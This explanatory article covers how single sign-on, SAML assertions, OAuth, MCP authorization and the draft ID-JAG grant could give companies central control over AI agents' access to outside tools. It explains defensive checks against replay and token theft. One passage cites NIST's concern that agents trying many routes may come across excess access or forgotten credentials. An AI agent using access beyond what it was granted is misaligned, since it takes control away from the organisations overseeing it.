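# Central identity providers and short-lived assertions as a model for AI agents' access to external tools

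## Single sign-on, API access and the credentials agents use today

Single sign-on lets an organisation's employees log in once, at a central system, and then use many outside services without a separate password for each. The central system, called the identity provider (IdP), authenticates users and signs short-lived statements about them, known as assertions, each addressed to one service. A service that accepts these assertions instead of checking passwords itself is called a relying service. The classic standard for single sign-on is SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), and OpenID Connect is a newer one that does much the same job. Companies like single sign-on because they can decide who may use which service, and revoke that access, in one place.

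AI agents fit poorly with single sign-on. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions, such as calls to outside services, to complete a task. To be useful in a company, it needs access to the services that employees use. It usually reaches them through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, instead of the login page. APIs have their own credentials, which mostly developed separately from single sign-on.

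For example, an Acme employee named Alice might use an outside vendor's agent to manage her customer accounts. The agent reads and updates entries in a customer-records service and reads and posts messages in a chat service. Two other companies own these services. Alice logs in to both through Acme's identity provider. The agent also needs access to both, and how it gets that access determines how much control Acme keeps.

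### Authentication, authorization and signatures

Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorization determines what they may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, meaning that every party can check that claims and credentials remain unaltered. When Alice opens the chat service, Acme's identity provider authenticates her. The chat service then normally uses its own authorization rules to decide whether she may delete a channel. Single sign-on mainly handles authentication, but it also provides coarse authorization, since Acme can refuse her access to the service altogether. Her successful login is not evidence that she wanted a vendor's agent to read her messages.

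The chat service can trust a statement from Acme because it carries a digital signature. The identity provider holds a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. It calculates the signature from the private key and the text of the statement, then attaches it to the statement. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the text. If somebody changes one character of the text, the test fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. So the chat service can check a statement about Alice by itself, without handling her password.

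SAML statements use XML, a markup format. Newer standards mostly use the JSON Web Token (JWT), a compact string in three parts: a header giving the token type and signing method, a body of named values or "claims", and the signature. The signature doesn't hide the claims, so anyone who obtains the token can read them unless the issuer also encrypts it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard, includes a sample token whose claims include the identity provider that issued it, a user number and the chat service it is meant for. The token expires 1,000 seconds after issue, a little under 17 minutes.

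### Keys, consent screens and tokens

The simplest way to give a program access to an API is an API key, a long random string that the service generates and the program sends with every request. Alice can create a key on the customer-records service's settings page and paste it into the agent's configuration in about a minute. The key typically works for anyone who has a copy until somebody cancels it, and it often allows everything her account can do.

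OAuth 2.0 is the standard alternative to API keys. It was originally designed to replace a worse practice, in which users gave other applications their passwords. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and gets far more access than it needs. The user can't limit how long the access lasts, and can't revoke it for one application without changing the password, which revokes it for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything it protects. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

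In OAuth's vocabulary the application that asks for access is the client; here that is the application that runs Alice's agent. The chat service, like any tool that supports OAuth, has an authorization server, the system that issues tokens for its API. A connection comes about like this:

1. The client sends Alice's browser to the chat service's authorization server, along with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading messages.
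2. Alice logs in there, if she hasn't already. Because the chat service uses single sign-on, this step may take her through Acme's identity provider.
3. The authorization server shows a consent screen with the name of the application and the permissions it has asked for. Alice clicks "Allow".
4. Her browser returns to the client with a one-time code. The client sends the code to the authorization server and gets an access token back.
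5. The client sends the access token with each API call, and the API checks it before answering.

Access tokens are usually short-lived, so Hardt lets the authorization server also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client uses to obtain new access tokens without a new login. This matters for agents because a refresh token lets the software keep working after Alice has closed her laptop. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one just like a stolen API key. But an access token expires, its scopes limit what it can be used for, and the service can cancel one client's grant without affecting the others.

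Many agents now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that developers previously had to write a custom integration for every data source. With MCP, the owner of a service puts an MCP server in front of it, and any AI application with an MCP client can connect. The MCP documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port.

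MCP gives agents a standard way to connect to tools, and it uses OAuth for authorization. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a protected server refuses any request without a token and points the client to the right authorization server. The client then opens the user's browser to ask for consent, and must attach the resulting access token to every later request. Servers must reject tokens meant for other servers. This scheme is optional, however, and covers only servers that the client reaches over HTTP. For a server that runs as a local program on Alice's machine and exchanges data with the client directly, the specification recommends taking credentials "from the environment", meaning from settings on that machine. The credential will often be a pasted key. Acme therefore can't infer much about which credential an agent is using from the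 fact that it uses MCP.

### Connections that bypass the identity provider

When Alice logs in to the chat service through Acme's identity provider (IdP), Acme can require a second factor, refuse her because she has changed departments, and log the attempt. When her agent connects to the same service, the OAuth exchange runs directly between the vendor's application and the chat service. Parecki and colleagues write that this exchange "is not visible to the IdP used to log in to each app".

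The second step in the list above can obscure this, because the identity provider may well handle a login in the middle of the exchange. That login only signs Alice in to chat. She consents afterwards, on the chat service's own page, so Acme's logs look the same whether she then read her messages or gave an outside vendor's agent standing access to them.

| How the agent gets in | Who the service takes the caller to be | What the identity provider can log |
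| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's own password | Alice | A login by Alice |
| A pasted API key | The owner of the key | Nothing |
| An OAuth grant | The client, acting for Alice | Alice's login at most, never the consent |

Suppose Acme has 200 employees and wants each of them to use the agent with 10 tools. Every employee has to consent once per tool, which makes 200 × 10 = 2,000 consents, with records held by ten different companies. Each consent covers one client at one service, so a second AI application brings the total to 4,000. If Acme could instead write one central policy per tool (for instance, that the sales team may connect the agent to the customer-records service), its administrators would make ten decisions in place of the employees' 2,000. Each employee's client would still need its own tokens. When an employee leaves, Acme would only have to disable one account instead of tracking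 down ten grants at ten services.

The MCP project gives much the same account of its standard model. According to its *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documentation, new employees may have to authorize dozens of services by hand, and when they leave, somebody has to revoke access at each one. The project's blog post announcing a central alternative adds that security teams have no audit trail across these grants and can't stop an employee from connecting a personal account to a work tool. The documentation also calls the per-user model ideal for consumers, which seems right, since their data is theirs to share. But Alice's customer records belong to Acme, and this model gives Acme no part in the decision to share them.

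Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, which announced the same feature for its Claude products in June 2026, quotes customers and partners on what they did before. An IT engineer at a company of 2,000 employees describes a queue of OAuth approvals for every new hire. The security chief of Supabase, a database company, says that the only ways to use its product through Claude were to be an owner of the organisation's account or to give everyone on the team personal access tokens, in effect API keys tied to a person. These are testimonials in a product launch, but the second is an awkward admission for a security chief, and it shows how people end up with static keys even when nobody thinks they are a good idea.

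Surveys suggest that many organisations run agents on borrowed or static credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 and found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. In a separate survey of 228 professionals in January 2026, which the alliance reported in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% relied on shared service accounts (logins that belong to no particular person) and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Some organisations used several of these methods at once. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because two companies that sell identity products, Strata Identity and Aembit, paid for the surveys and helped write the questions, and the first survey doesn't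 separate plans from current use. It is more plausible that a large minority of organisations use such credentials, since doing so takes the least effort.

### The case for building on existing identity systems

In *Back to the Future*, a blog post published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies should fix this with the identity standards they already have. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), which proposed a project to show how such standards could apply to agents. The August post draws on the formal responses to that paper, which numbered more than 600 according to Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*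 (2026).

Its thesis is that the rush to deploy agents is bringing back mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. People give agents their own passwords, and then nobody can show whether the person or the agent made a payment or opened a health record. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Developers give agents static keys and leave them in configuration files and logs, where a key can remain valid long after an agent that existed for only minutes is gone. The proposed remedy is short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that only one named service accepts, along with methods such as DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client so that a stolen token can't be used without that key.

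Switching to OAuth is not enough, according to the post. A modern token can still grant far too much access, and an agent that tries many routes to its goal is more likely than a person to come across that excess access or a forgotten credential. The problem is worse for agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account, because everything they do looks like the employee's work. NIST recommends confining these agents to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limited access.

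NIST is also wary of asking a human to approve each step. It compares the result to attacks in which a thief who has a password sends repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. A user whose agent keeps asking for permission learns to click "Allow" without reading. Acme's 2,000 consent screens may therefore provide much less oversight than their number suggests.

The post names no specific incidents and gives no measurements, so it is best read as the judgment of experienced practitioners. It also acknowledges that consumer agents are a harder case, because the service has little or no control over the agent's identity and may be unable to tell the agent from a person. NIST published a second post in October, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

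South and colleagues had taken a similar position in January 2025. A calendar application already gets access to a user's calendar through OAuth, and they see no reason why an agent should need something fundamentally different. They would, however, add credentials that identify the agent and the person it acts for. Reusing existing systems is also practical, because the chat service and the customer-records service already trust Acme's identity provider for logins, and Acme already has a routine for adding people when they join and removing them when they leave. With a wholly new identity system, that trust would have to be established again with each service.

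By contrast, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that identity systems for agents can't be derived by extending those built for humans, because agents are easy to copy, often keep no memory between sessions and can respond differently to identical inputs. In their review of standards, they rate SAML "Fails" because it assumes a session and a person at a browser. That is a fair description of how SAML delivers its statements, but a weaker objection to the statements themselves, since a signature, a named recipient and a short expiry don't depend on a browser. OpenID Connect and the newer drafts keep all three. Their criticism of OAuth is harder to answer. They accept that it handles a single handover well, such as Alice's to her agent, but find that it has no adequate way to follow authority through a chain of agents. They also point out that a credential can verify what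 an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, and neither NIST nor South and colleagues propose a credential that would guarantee behaviour.

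## How a SAML assertion is issued, checked and turned into a session

Companies still use SAML 2.0, which the standards body OASIS published in March 2005. The core document, *Assertions and Protocols* (OASIS, 2005), defines what an assertion may contain. A companion document, *Profiles* (OASIS, 2005), specifies how an identity provider and a relying service use assertions to log a person in through a browser. *SAML Version 2.0 Errata 05* (OASIS, 2012) corrects original wording that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong.

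### Alice's login to the chat service

Acme and the chat service have to set up trust before anyone can log in. Their administrators exchange identifiers, the web addresses for messages and the identity provider's public key. After that, a login goes like this:

1. Alice opens a channel in the chat service. Her browser has no session there, so the service has to find out who she is.
2. The service picks an identity provider. SAML leaves the method open, and many services simply ask for a work email address.
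3. The service writes an authentication request, which contains its own identifier and a unique ID for the request. It then redirects Alice's browser to Acme's identity provider with the request attached.
4. The identity provider authenticates Alice by whatever means Acme has chosen. If she logged in earlier that morning, it can reuse that session, unless the request demands a fresh login.
5. The identity provider writes an assertion about her, signs it and returns it to her browser inside a response message. The browser posts the response to a fixed address at the chat service, which SAML calls the assertion consumer service.
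6. The chat service checks the response. If everything is in order, it opens a session and displays the channel.

The identity provider and the chat service need no direct connection during any of this, because Alice's browser carries the messages in both directions. This makes SAML easy to deploy between companies. It also means that everything the chat service learns about Alice arrives through a machine it has no reason to trust, and most of the fields in the assertion exist to deal with that. (SAML also has a variant in which the browser carries only a short reference, and the service uses it to collect the response from the identity provider directly.)

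A request can specify the address where the identity provider should send its response, and the request doesn't have to be signed. An attacker could therefore send Alice to Acme's identity provider with a request that names the chat service but gives the attacker's own address, and collect a genuine assertion about her. To prevent this, OASIS requires the identity provider to verify that the address belongs to the service, whether or not the request is signed.

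### What the assertion contains

The draft on API access by Parecki and colleagues includes a sample SAML assertion for Alice, a user logging in to a web application. An assertion for the chat service would have the same form. All times are on 1 March 2025.

| Field | Value in the sample | What the field helps prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | The identity provider's identifier | Confusing one company's users with another's |
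| Subject and NameID | Alice's email address | Logging in the wrong person |
| SubjectConfirmationData: Recipient | The application's login address | Delivery to a different address |
| SubjectConfirmationData: NotOnOrAfter | 12:39:56, five minutes after issue | Logging in with an old assertion |
| SubjectConfirmationData: InResponseTo | Absent | Responses that the service never asked for |
| Conditions | Valid from 12:34:56 to 13:34:56 | Any reliance on the assertion outside that hour |
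| AudienceRestriction | The application's identifier | Reuse at a different service |
| AuthnStatement | Password login at 12:30:00 | Accepting a login that is too old or too weak |
| AttributeStatement | Given name: Alice | Relying on the service's own outdated records |
| Signature | Absent | Forgery and alteration |

The sample assertion has no signature and no InResponseTo field. When the response travels as a form post, the identity provider must sign either each assertion or, as the 2012 errata clarify, the whole response around it, so a service would have to reject the sample unless the surrounding response were signed. Without InResponseTo, the service could accept it only as an "unsolicited" response, which an identity provider sends when Alice starts from an icon on Acme's own portal, without a request from the chat service.

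Besides checking the signature, the chat service has to check which identity provider issued the assertion, because its other customers have their own providers. Suppose an administrator at one of them, Globex, issues an assertion with Alice's email address as the NameID. The signature is valid because Globex's own key produced it. If the chat service looked only at the NameID, it would let the administrator into Alice's account at Acme. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, part of its digital identity guidelines, forbids a service from processing a subject's identifier without accounting for the identity provider that issued it.

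An email address is also a risky identifier, because Acme may give the same address to a different Alice in a few years. SAML's "persistent" type of NameID avoids this problem, because OASIS forbids identity providers from ever reassigning one to another person. NIST advises against email addresses in these identifiers in general, and prohibits them at its second assurance level and above.

The audience restriction protects against dishonest or compromised services that try to reuse the assertions they receive. Acme's employees may also use a lunch-ordering site that accepts logins from the same identity provider. Each time Alice orders lunch, the site receives a genuine signed assertion about her, which someone there could try presenting to the chat service. According to NIST's *Guidance for Relying Parties*, this attack is common. Legitimate logins work without the audience check, so nothing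 visibly fails when a service skips it.

The core SAML specification treats the audience restriction partly as a legal disclaimer. An identity provider can't stop other services from acting on an assertion that reaches them, so it uses the restriction to state that it offers them no warranty. OASIS even discusses how likely a court is to uphold this disclaimer. The rules for browser login are stricter. Every assertion must include the service's identifier as an audience, and the service must reject any assertion addressed only to others.

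The sample has two expiry times. The earlier one, in SubjectConfirmationData, limits how long anyone can use the assertion to log in. The later one, in Conditions, limits how long the assertion as a whole is valid, including for any further use the service makes of it. If a service checked only the later time, a thief could log in with a stolen assertion for an hour instead of five minutes.

InResponseTo contains the ID of the request from step 3. It is meant to stop an attacker from making Alice's browser deliver a response she never asked for. Such a response might log her in to the attacker's account, where he can later read whatever she posts. The field doesn't fully solve this, because the attacker can start a login himself and obtain a response with a valid request ID. The service also has to ensure that the response comes back through the browser that made the request, and OASIS suggests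 using cookies for this. The errata add that neither measure helps if the service has to accept unsolicited responses, so it should have a way to turn off support for them.

The authentication statement records when and how Alice logged in. In the sample, she entered her password 4 minutes and 56 seconds before the identity provider issued the assertion, so it was probably reusing an existing session. A service that requires a second factor can check the statement and find that Alice used only a password. The service can also include that requirement in its request, and the identity provider must return an error if it can't meet the requirement.

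### The relying service's checks

Browser login uses what SAML calls a bearer assertion. As with a bearer token, the service accepts it from whoever delivers it, within the limits set in SubjectConfirmationData. OASIS lists the checks that the service must make but doesn't prescribe a complete order. The signature has to come early, because OASIS forbids a service to rely on the contents of an assertion with an invalid signature. A sensible procedure is:

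1. Read the issuer and look it up among the identity providers that the service trusts. If it isn't there, stop.
2. Verify the signature with the public key on file for that issuer. From here on, use only data that the signature covers, since an attacker can add unsigned data around it.
3. Check that Recipient matches the address at which the response arrived.
4. Check that NotOnOrAfter in SubjectConfirmationData hasn't passed, with a small allowance for differences between the two companies' clocks.
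5. Check that InResponseTo matches a request that the service sent from this browser. If the response is unsolicited, check that the field is absent and that the service allows such responses.
6. Evaluate the conditions. The current time must fall within the validity period, and the service's identifier must appear in every audience restriction.
7. Look up the assertion's ID in a list of IDs already used. If it is there, stop. Otherwise add it, and keep it until the assertion can no longer pass step 4.
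8. Find the local account that matches the issuer and NameID together, and check that the authentication statement meets the service's requirements.
9. Work out Alice's permissions and open a session.

If any check fails, or if the service can't evaluate a condition, the service should discard the assertion and refuse to open a session with it. An identity provider can add its own conditions, and a service that doesn't understand one must reject the assertion instead of ignoring the condition.

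Step 7 prevents replay. If a thief copies Alice's assertion as it passes through her browser, the copy is identical to the original, so it also passes the signature, recipient, audience and time checks. The list of used IDs ensures that only the first one delivered works. That may be the thief's copy, which is another reason to tie each response to the browser that made the request.

The list stays small because the login window is short. A service with 1,000 logins a minute and a five-minute window has to store about 5,000 IDs, plus a few more to allow for clock differences. With a one-hour window, it would have to store 60,000. A developer who confuses the two expiry times in the sample can make a stolen assertion reusable. If the service deletes the ID at 12:39:56, as the rule permits, but accepts the assertion until 13:34:56, a thief has 55 minutes to use it again.

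Browser login does not rely on SAML's OneTimeUse condition to prevent replay. Every login assertion is already limited to one use without the flag because "SSO does not allow reuse, period", according to a 2020 answer on an OASIS mailing list for SAML developers.

The replay rule appears under the heading for form posts and is mandatory for services that accept them. Whether it applies more widely has been debated. In *potential errata in SSO Profile*, a 2006 exchange on the OASIS committee's list, one participant argued that services must prevent replay however the assertion arrives. Another agreed only "to a degree", since it depends on which attacks one is worried about.

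Replay protection is easy to leave out in practice. Entr'ouvert's bug report *SAML response replay is possible in some cases* describes how Lasso, a SAML software library, accepted the same response twice within one session. The maintainer replied that "real replay protection" is the job of the calling application, because Lasso is stateless and keeps no record between calls. That is a reasonable design, but a developer who assumes that the library handles replay protection will build a service without it, and ordinary logins won't reveal the problem.

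OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Holder-of-Key Web Browser SSO Profile* defines a stronger alternative to bearer assertions. The browser presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The identity provider ties the assertion to that key, so a copied assertion is useless without it. DPoP applies much the same idea to OAuth tokens.

### How attributes become permissions

The chat service has identified Alice, but it still has to determine what she can do. The attribute statement can help. An attribute is a name with one or more values, such as a department or a list of groups. Acme's identity provider might report that Alice is in the "sales" department and the "channel-managers" group.

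These words have no built-in meaning for the chat service. Its administrator, who may well be an Acme employee working in the service's settings, has to write rules that connect them to local permissions:

- If the department is "sales", Alice may read and post in the customer channels.
- If the groups include "channel-managers", she may also create and archive channels.
- If no rule matches, she gets the permissions of an ordinary member.

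Both sides have to agree on the names in advance, and SAML compares text strings exactly, so "Sales" and "sales" are different values. If Acme renames a group without telling anyone, the rule stops matching without an error. With the rules above, Alice would lose some permissions. A rule that denies access, such as one that blocks everyone in the group "contractors", would instead give people too much access.

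The identity provider decides which attributes to disclose. A service can request particular attributes, but OASIS allows the identity provider to ignore the request or send something else. NIST expects a company to make this decision for all its users, through a list of approved services. Alice normally sees no consent screen when she logs in to chat, because Acme has already decided which of her attributes the service may receive.

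The chat service decides how to use the attributes. It may ignore them, combine them with settings in Alice's local account, or refuse her entry even though the assertion is valid. The core document also defines a statement with which an identity provider can report that it has permitted or denied access to a specific resource, but browser login requires only the authentication statement, and services generally make the final decision themselves. This is sensible because the chat service has the information about private channels and message ownership, which Acme's identity provider lacks. The disadvantage for Acme is that it can refuse Alice entry or change her groups, but otherwise depends on the service's rules.

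### The session outlives the assertion

Once the checks are done, the service may open a session "using any session mechanism it chooses", as OASIS puts it. This is usually a cookie, a small piece of data that Alice's browser sends back with every later request. From then on, the service checks the cookie instead of the assertion.

The assertion's short life therefore has little effect on how long Alice stays logged in. Suppose she logs in at 12:35 with the sample assertion and the chat service keeps sessions open for 12 hours. Nobody can log in with that assertion after 12:39:56, but her session runs until 00:35. If Acme moves her out of the sales team at 13:00, the service may go on applying the groups it read at 12:35, because nothing in the login procedure notifies it of the change. OASIS also notes that the assertion's time limits don't guarantee that its contents stay true, even during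 the validity period.

The identity provider can add a time limit for the session, called SessionNotOnOrAfter. The 2005 core document defined it as the end of Alice's session with the identity provider. The 2012 errata from OASIS redefine it as an upper bound on any session that a service derives from the assertion. This limit can be independent of the assertion's own expiry, so an assertion valid for five minutes can allow an eight-hour session. The field is optional, and the sample doesn't have it. A service that receives it "should" end the session on time, which in standards is weaker than "must". To end a session earlier, for instance because Alice has left Acme, the identity provider has to contact the service separately.

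Letting the session outlast the assertion is a tolerable compromise for a person at a browser, because otherwise Alice would have to go back through the identity provider every five minutes. But the short expiry then protects only the login, when the assertion is passing through the browser and is easiest to steal. The cookie that replaces the assertion is also a bearer credential, and it usually lasts much longer.

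### Logging in gives no access to the API

A SAML login gives Alice a session on the chat service's website. Her agent needs to call the service's API, which normally expects an access token, and none of the six steps produces one.

The agent can't present an assertion to the API instead. The assertion for the chat service could be used only once, and Alice has already used it. If she also logged in to the agent vendor's application through Acme, the vendor holds a second assertion, but its audience is the vendor, so the chat service must refuse it for the same reason it refuses one from the lunch-ordering site. A standard login assertion also has no scopes, so it can't limit the agent to reading messages, and it has no field to identify the client making the calls.

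SAML can also work outside ordinary browsers. OASIS defines a login procedure for "enhanced clients", programs that can determine which identity provider to use and carry messages between it and the service. This weakens the objection by Otsuka and colleagues that SAML assumes a person at a browser. But it doesn't help much with the API, because the service has to support the procedure and the result is still a session in Alice's name, with all her permissions. An agent that operates Alice's browser also acts in her name with all her permissions.

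An assertion can still serve as evidence that Alice has logged in. In the design by Parecki and colleagues, the vendor's application takes its SAML assertion back to Acme's identity provider and exchanges it for an OAuth credential. The identity provider must first check that it addressed the assertion to that application, so that a vendor can't exchange an assertion meant for another application.

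## How the identity provider vouches for an agent to another company's API

In an ordinary OAuth connection, Alice's agent gets an access token for the chat service's API after Alice clicks "Allow", and Acme's identity provider plays no part in that approval. Parecki and colleagues' design has the identity provider sign a short-lived statement, addressed to the chat service's authorization server, that identifies Alice and the vendor's application and can list the access Acme permits. The application then exchanges the statement for an access token. The statement is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), and the industry calls the pattern Cross-App Access (XAA).

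In OAuth, a grant is whatever a client presents to obtain an access token. In the consent procedure, the grant is the one-time code that Alice's browser brings back. The ID-JAG replaces that code, so Alice sees no consent screen at the chat service. Acme's administrators have already decided whether to allow the access, much as they decide which of her attributes a service receives when she logs in.

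The details are still open to change, because the specification is a draft. Those given here are from version 04, dated 21 May 2026.

### What the companies set up beforehand

The vendor's application and the chat service must both already accept logins from Acme's identity provider. Cross-App Access then needs some further preparation:

- The vendor registers its application as an OAuth client with Acme's identity provider, and separately with the chat service's authorization server.
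- The chat service configures its authorization server to accept ID-JAGs from Acme's identity provider.
- Acme's administrators permit the application to act for users at the chat service, with a specific set of scopes.

Because the application is registered with both Acme's identity provider and the chat service, it usually has a different client ID at each. The ID-JAG must contain the chat service's client ID, so the identity provider needs a record of it, which the draft leaves to the companies to supply. With two AI applications and ten tools, Acme would have up to 20 records to maintain. Alternatively, the application can use a web address as its client ID everywhere and publish its details at that address. Parecki and colleagues use this approach in their example of an AI agent.

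### From login to API call

Suppose the vendor's application uses OpenID Connect for logins. The connection then works like this:

1. Alice logs in to the application through Acme's identity provider. The application receives an ID token, which is OpenID Connect's equivalent of a SAML assertion: a signed JWT about Alice, with the application as its audience.
2. The agent needs to read a channel, so the application calls the chat service's API without a token. The API refuses the call and points to a document that names its authorization server. That server's published settings show that it supports ID-JAGs.
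3. The application sends the ID token to Acme's identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for the chat service. This is a token exchange, the OAuth procedure for trading one token for another with a different audience or different rights.
4. The identity provider checks the request against Acme's policy and returns a signed ID-JAG.
5. The application sends the ID-JAG to the chat service's authorization server, together with the credentials that it holds there.
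6. The authorization server checks the ID-JAG, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
7. The application calls the API again, this time with the access token.

Alice's browser takes part only in the login. In SAML the browser carries the identity provider's statement to the service, whereas here the vendor's application carries it. The chat service doesn't have to trust the vendor to report Acme's decision honestly, because any change to the ID-JAG would invalidate the signature.

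The application can't skip the exchange and give the ID token directly to the chat service, because the ID token, like the vendor's SAML assertion, has the wrong audience and no scopes.

Step 2 establishes only that the authorization server can process ID-JAGs, not that it will accept one from Acme. Parecki and colleagues forbid authorization servers from using this public setting to list the identity providers they trust, because such a list would reveal business relationships. The application therefore has to try, and if that fails, it can use the ordinary consent screen.

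The draft doesn't require the chat service to turn off consent screens for Acme's employees. If the service leaves them on, a refusal by Acme's identity provider may just send Alice to a page where she can click "Allow" herself. Acme controls access only if the chat service also turns them off.

### The request and the grant

Suppose the application asks for permission to read, post and delete messages. Its request to Acme's identity provider, with addresses and type names shortened, would look roughly like this:

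```
grant_type            token-exchange
requested_token_type  id-jag
subject_token         (Alice's ID token)
subject_token_type    id_token
audience              auth.chat.example
resource              api.chat.example
scope                 messages.read messages.post messages.delete
client_assertion      (a JWT signed with the vendor's private key)
```

The audience is the authorization server that will receive the ID-JAG, and the resource is the API the agent is trying to call. The request has separate fields for them because one authorization server may issue tokens for several APIs. The last line authenticates the application to the identity provider.

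If Acme's policy allows reading and posting but not deleting, the identity provider can return an ID-JAG with these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "idp.acme.example",
  "sub": "U20417",
  "aud": "auth.chat.example",
  "client_id": "agent-vendor-at-chat",
  "resource": "api.chat.example",
  "scope": "messages.read messages.post",
  "jti": "b7e2094c",
  "iat": 1796000000,
  "exp": 1796000300
}
```

- **iss** is the issuer, Acme's identity provider.
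- **sub** is the subject, Alice. The value must be the identifier that the chat service would receive if she logged in there through OpenID Connect, so that the agent ends up in the same account.
- **aud** is the audience, the chat service's authorization server.
- **client_id** is the application's ID at the chat service.
- **resource** and **scope** are the API and the permissions that Acme has approved.
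- **jti** is a unique ID for this ID-JAG.
- **iat** and **exp** are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This ID-JAG lasts 300 seconds.

All of these are mandatory except the resource and the scope. If an ID-JAG has no scope, Acme has set no limit on permissions in it, and the chat service can apply only its own rules. The draft sets no maximum lifetime for an ID-JAG, and its examples use 60, 300 and 1,000 seconds.

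An ID-JAG can also state when and how Alice logged in. Parecki and colleagues recommend including her email address or her account number at the chat service. The service can then create an account for her if she has never logged in, so her agent could use the service before she does. Another optional claim, "act", can identify a party that acts for Alice, but the draft doesn't define how to use it.

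The identity provider returns the ID-JAG in a field called "access_token", a name that the token exchange standard requires for historical reasons. This could confuse developers, because the API won't accept the ID-JAG as an access token.

### The identity provider's checks

Before it issues the ID-JAG, Acme's identity provider has to:

1. Authenticate the application.
2. Validate the ID token and confirm that its audience is the same application, as it would for a SAML assertion.
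3. Consult Acme's policy on whether this application may act for Alice at the chat service, and with which API and scopes.
4. Put the access it has approved into the ID-JAG. If the scopes differ from those in the request, the response must also tell the application so.

The identity provider can refuse the request or approve only part of it. It can also return an error if Alice's login was too weak or too long ago. The application then has to send her back to log in, perhaps with a second factor, which works only if she is there.

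Because every ID-JAG comes from the identity provider, Acme can now log which application requested access to which service, for which employee and with which scopes. It still can't see the API calls that follow, so the log doesn't show whether the agent read one message or ten thousand.

### The chat service's checks

The chat service's authorization server has its own list:

1. Look up the issuer among the identity providers that it trusts, and verify the signature with that provider's key.
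2. Check that the header gives the type as an ID-JAG. Acme's identity provider also signs ID tokens, and this stops the server from mistaking one for the other.
3. Check that the audience is this authorization server and no other.
4. Check that the ID-JAG hasn't expired.
5. Check that the client ID matches the application that has just authenticated.
6. Find Alice's account.
7. Decide which of the approved APIs and scopes to grant, and issue an access token.

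If the server can't identify Alice or any of the other checks fails, it refuses the request.

Step 5 has no equivalent in SAML's browser login, which uses bearer assertions. A stolen ID-JAG is useless to a thief who doesn't also have the vendor's credentials at the chat service. This protection works only if the application can keep its credentials secret, which is realistic on a vendor's server but much harder for a program installed on thousands of laptops. Parecki and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary consent screen for programs that can't. They aren't entirely consistent about this, since one of their own use cases is an email program with no registration at either the identity provider or the authorization server.

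### The chat service still issues the access token

Only the chat service's own authorization server issues tokens that work at the chat service's API. Some other OAuth designs would let Acme's identity provider issue them, but Parecki and colleagues deliberately avoid this. The API needs no information about Acme's identity provider and still accepts tokens from one issuer.

This also gives the chat service the final decision. In the example, Acme approved reading and posting. If the chat service's settings allow outside applications only to read, the access token will contain only the read scope. The service could also refuse to issue a token, for instance because it has suspended the vendor. The draft lets the service reduce the scopes in the ID-JAG but has no provision for adding any, so the agent gets at most what both companies allow.

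SAML also leaves the final decision to the service, but an ID-JAG lets Acme approve more specific access, such as reading without posting. Acme still depends on the chat service to define useful scopes and enforce them.

### Where the design comes from

The ID-JAG combines several older standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes as numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 7522, from May 2015, lets a client exchange a SAML assertion for an access token at an authorization server. RFC 7523, published the same month, does the same for a JWT. An identity provider's signed statement could therefore serve as an OAuth grant from 2015, but neither standard specifies how the client obtains a statement addressed to another company's authorization server.

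RFC 8693, the token exchange standard of January 2020, filled that gap. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps. The client exchanges a token at its own authorization server for a JWT grant, then presents the grant to an authorization server in another organisation. The client can start with any token its own server accepts, and the procedure does not prescribe how permissions are represented.

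The ID-JAG is a stricter version for companies that share an identity provider. The client must start from a login assertion or, where the identity provider allows it, a refresh token from that provider. Parecki and colleagues require each grant to be limited to one authorization server, which Schwenkschuster and colleagues only recommend. These rules make it more likely that products from different companies will work together without custom agreements.

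Parecki and McGuinness (2024) posted the first version, *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, on 1 March 2024, and the IETF's OAuth working group took it over in September 2025. Version 04, the latest as of 22 October 2026, was due to expire on 22 November because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless replaced. The working group had not yet submitted it for approval, so developers who build on it should expect changes.

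The identity chaining document is much further along. The IETF's steering group approved it as a proposed standard in the summer of 2026 (DeCock, 2026, *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*). In late October, version 17 was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication.

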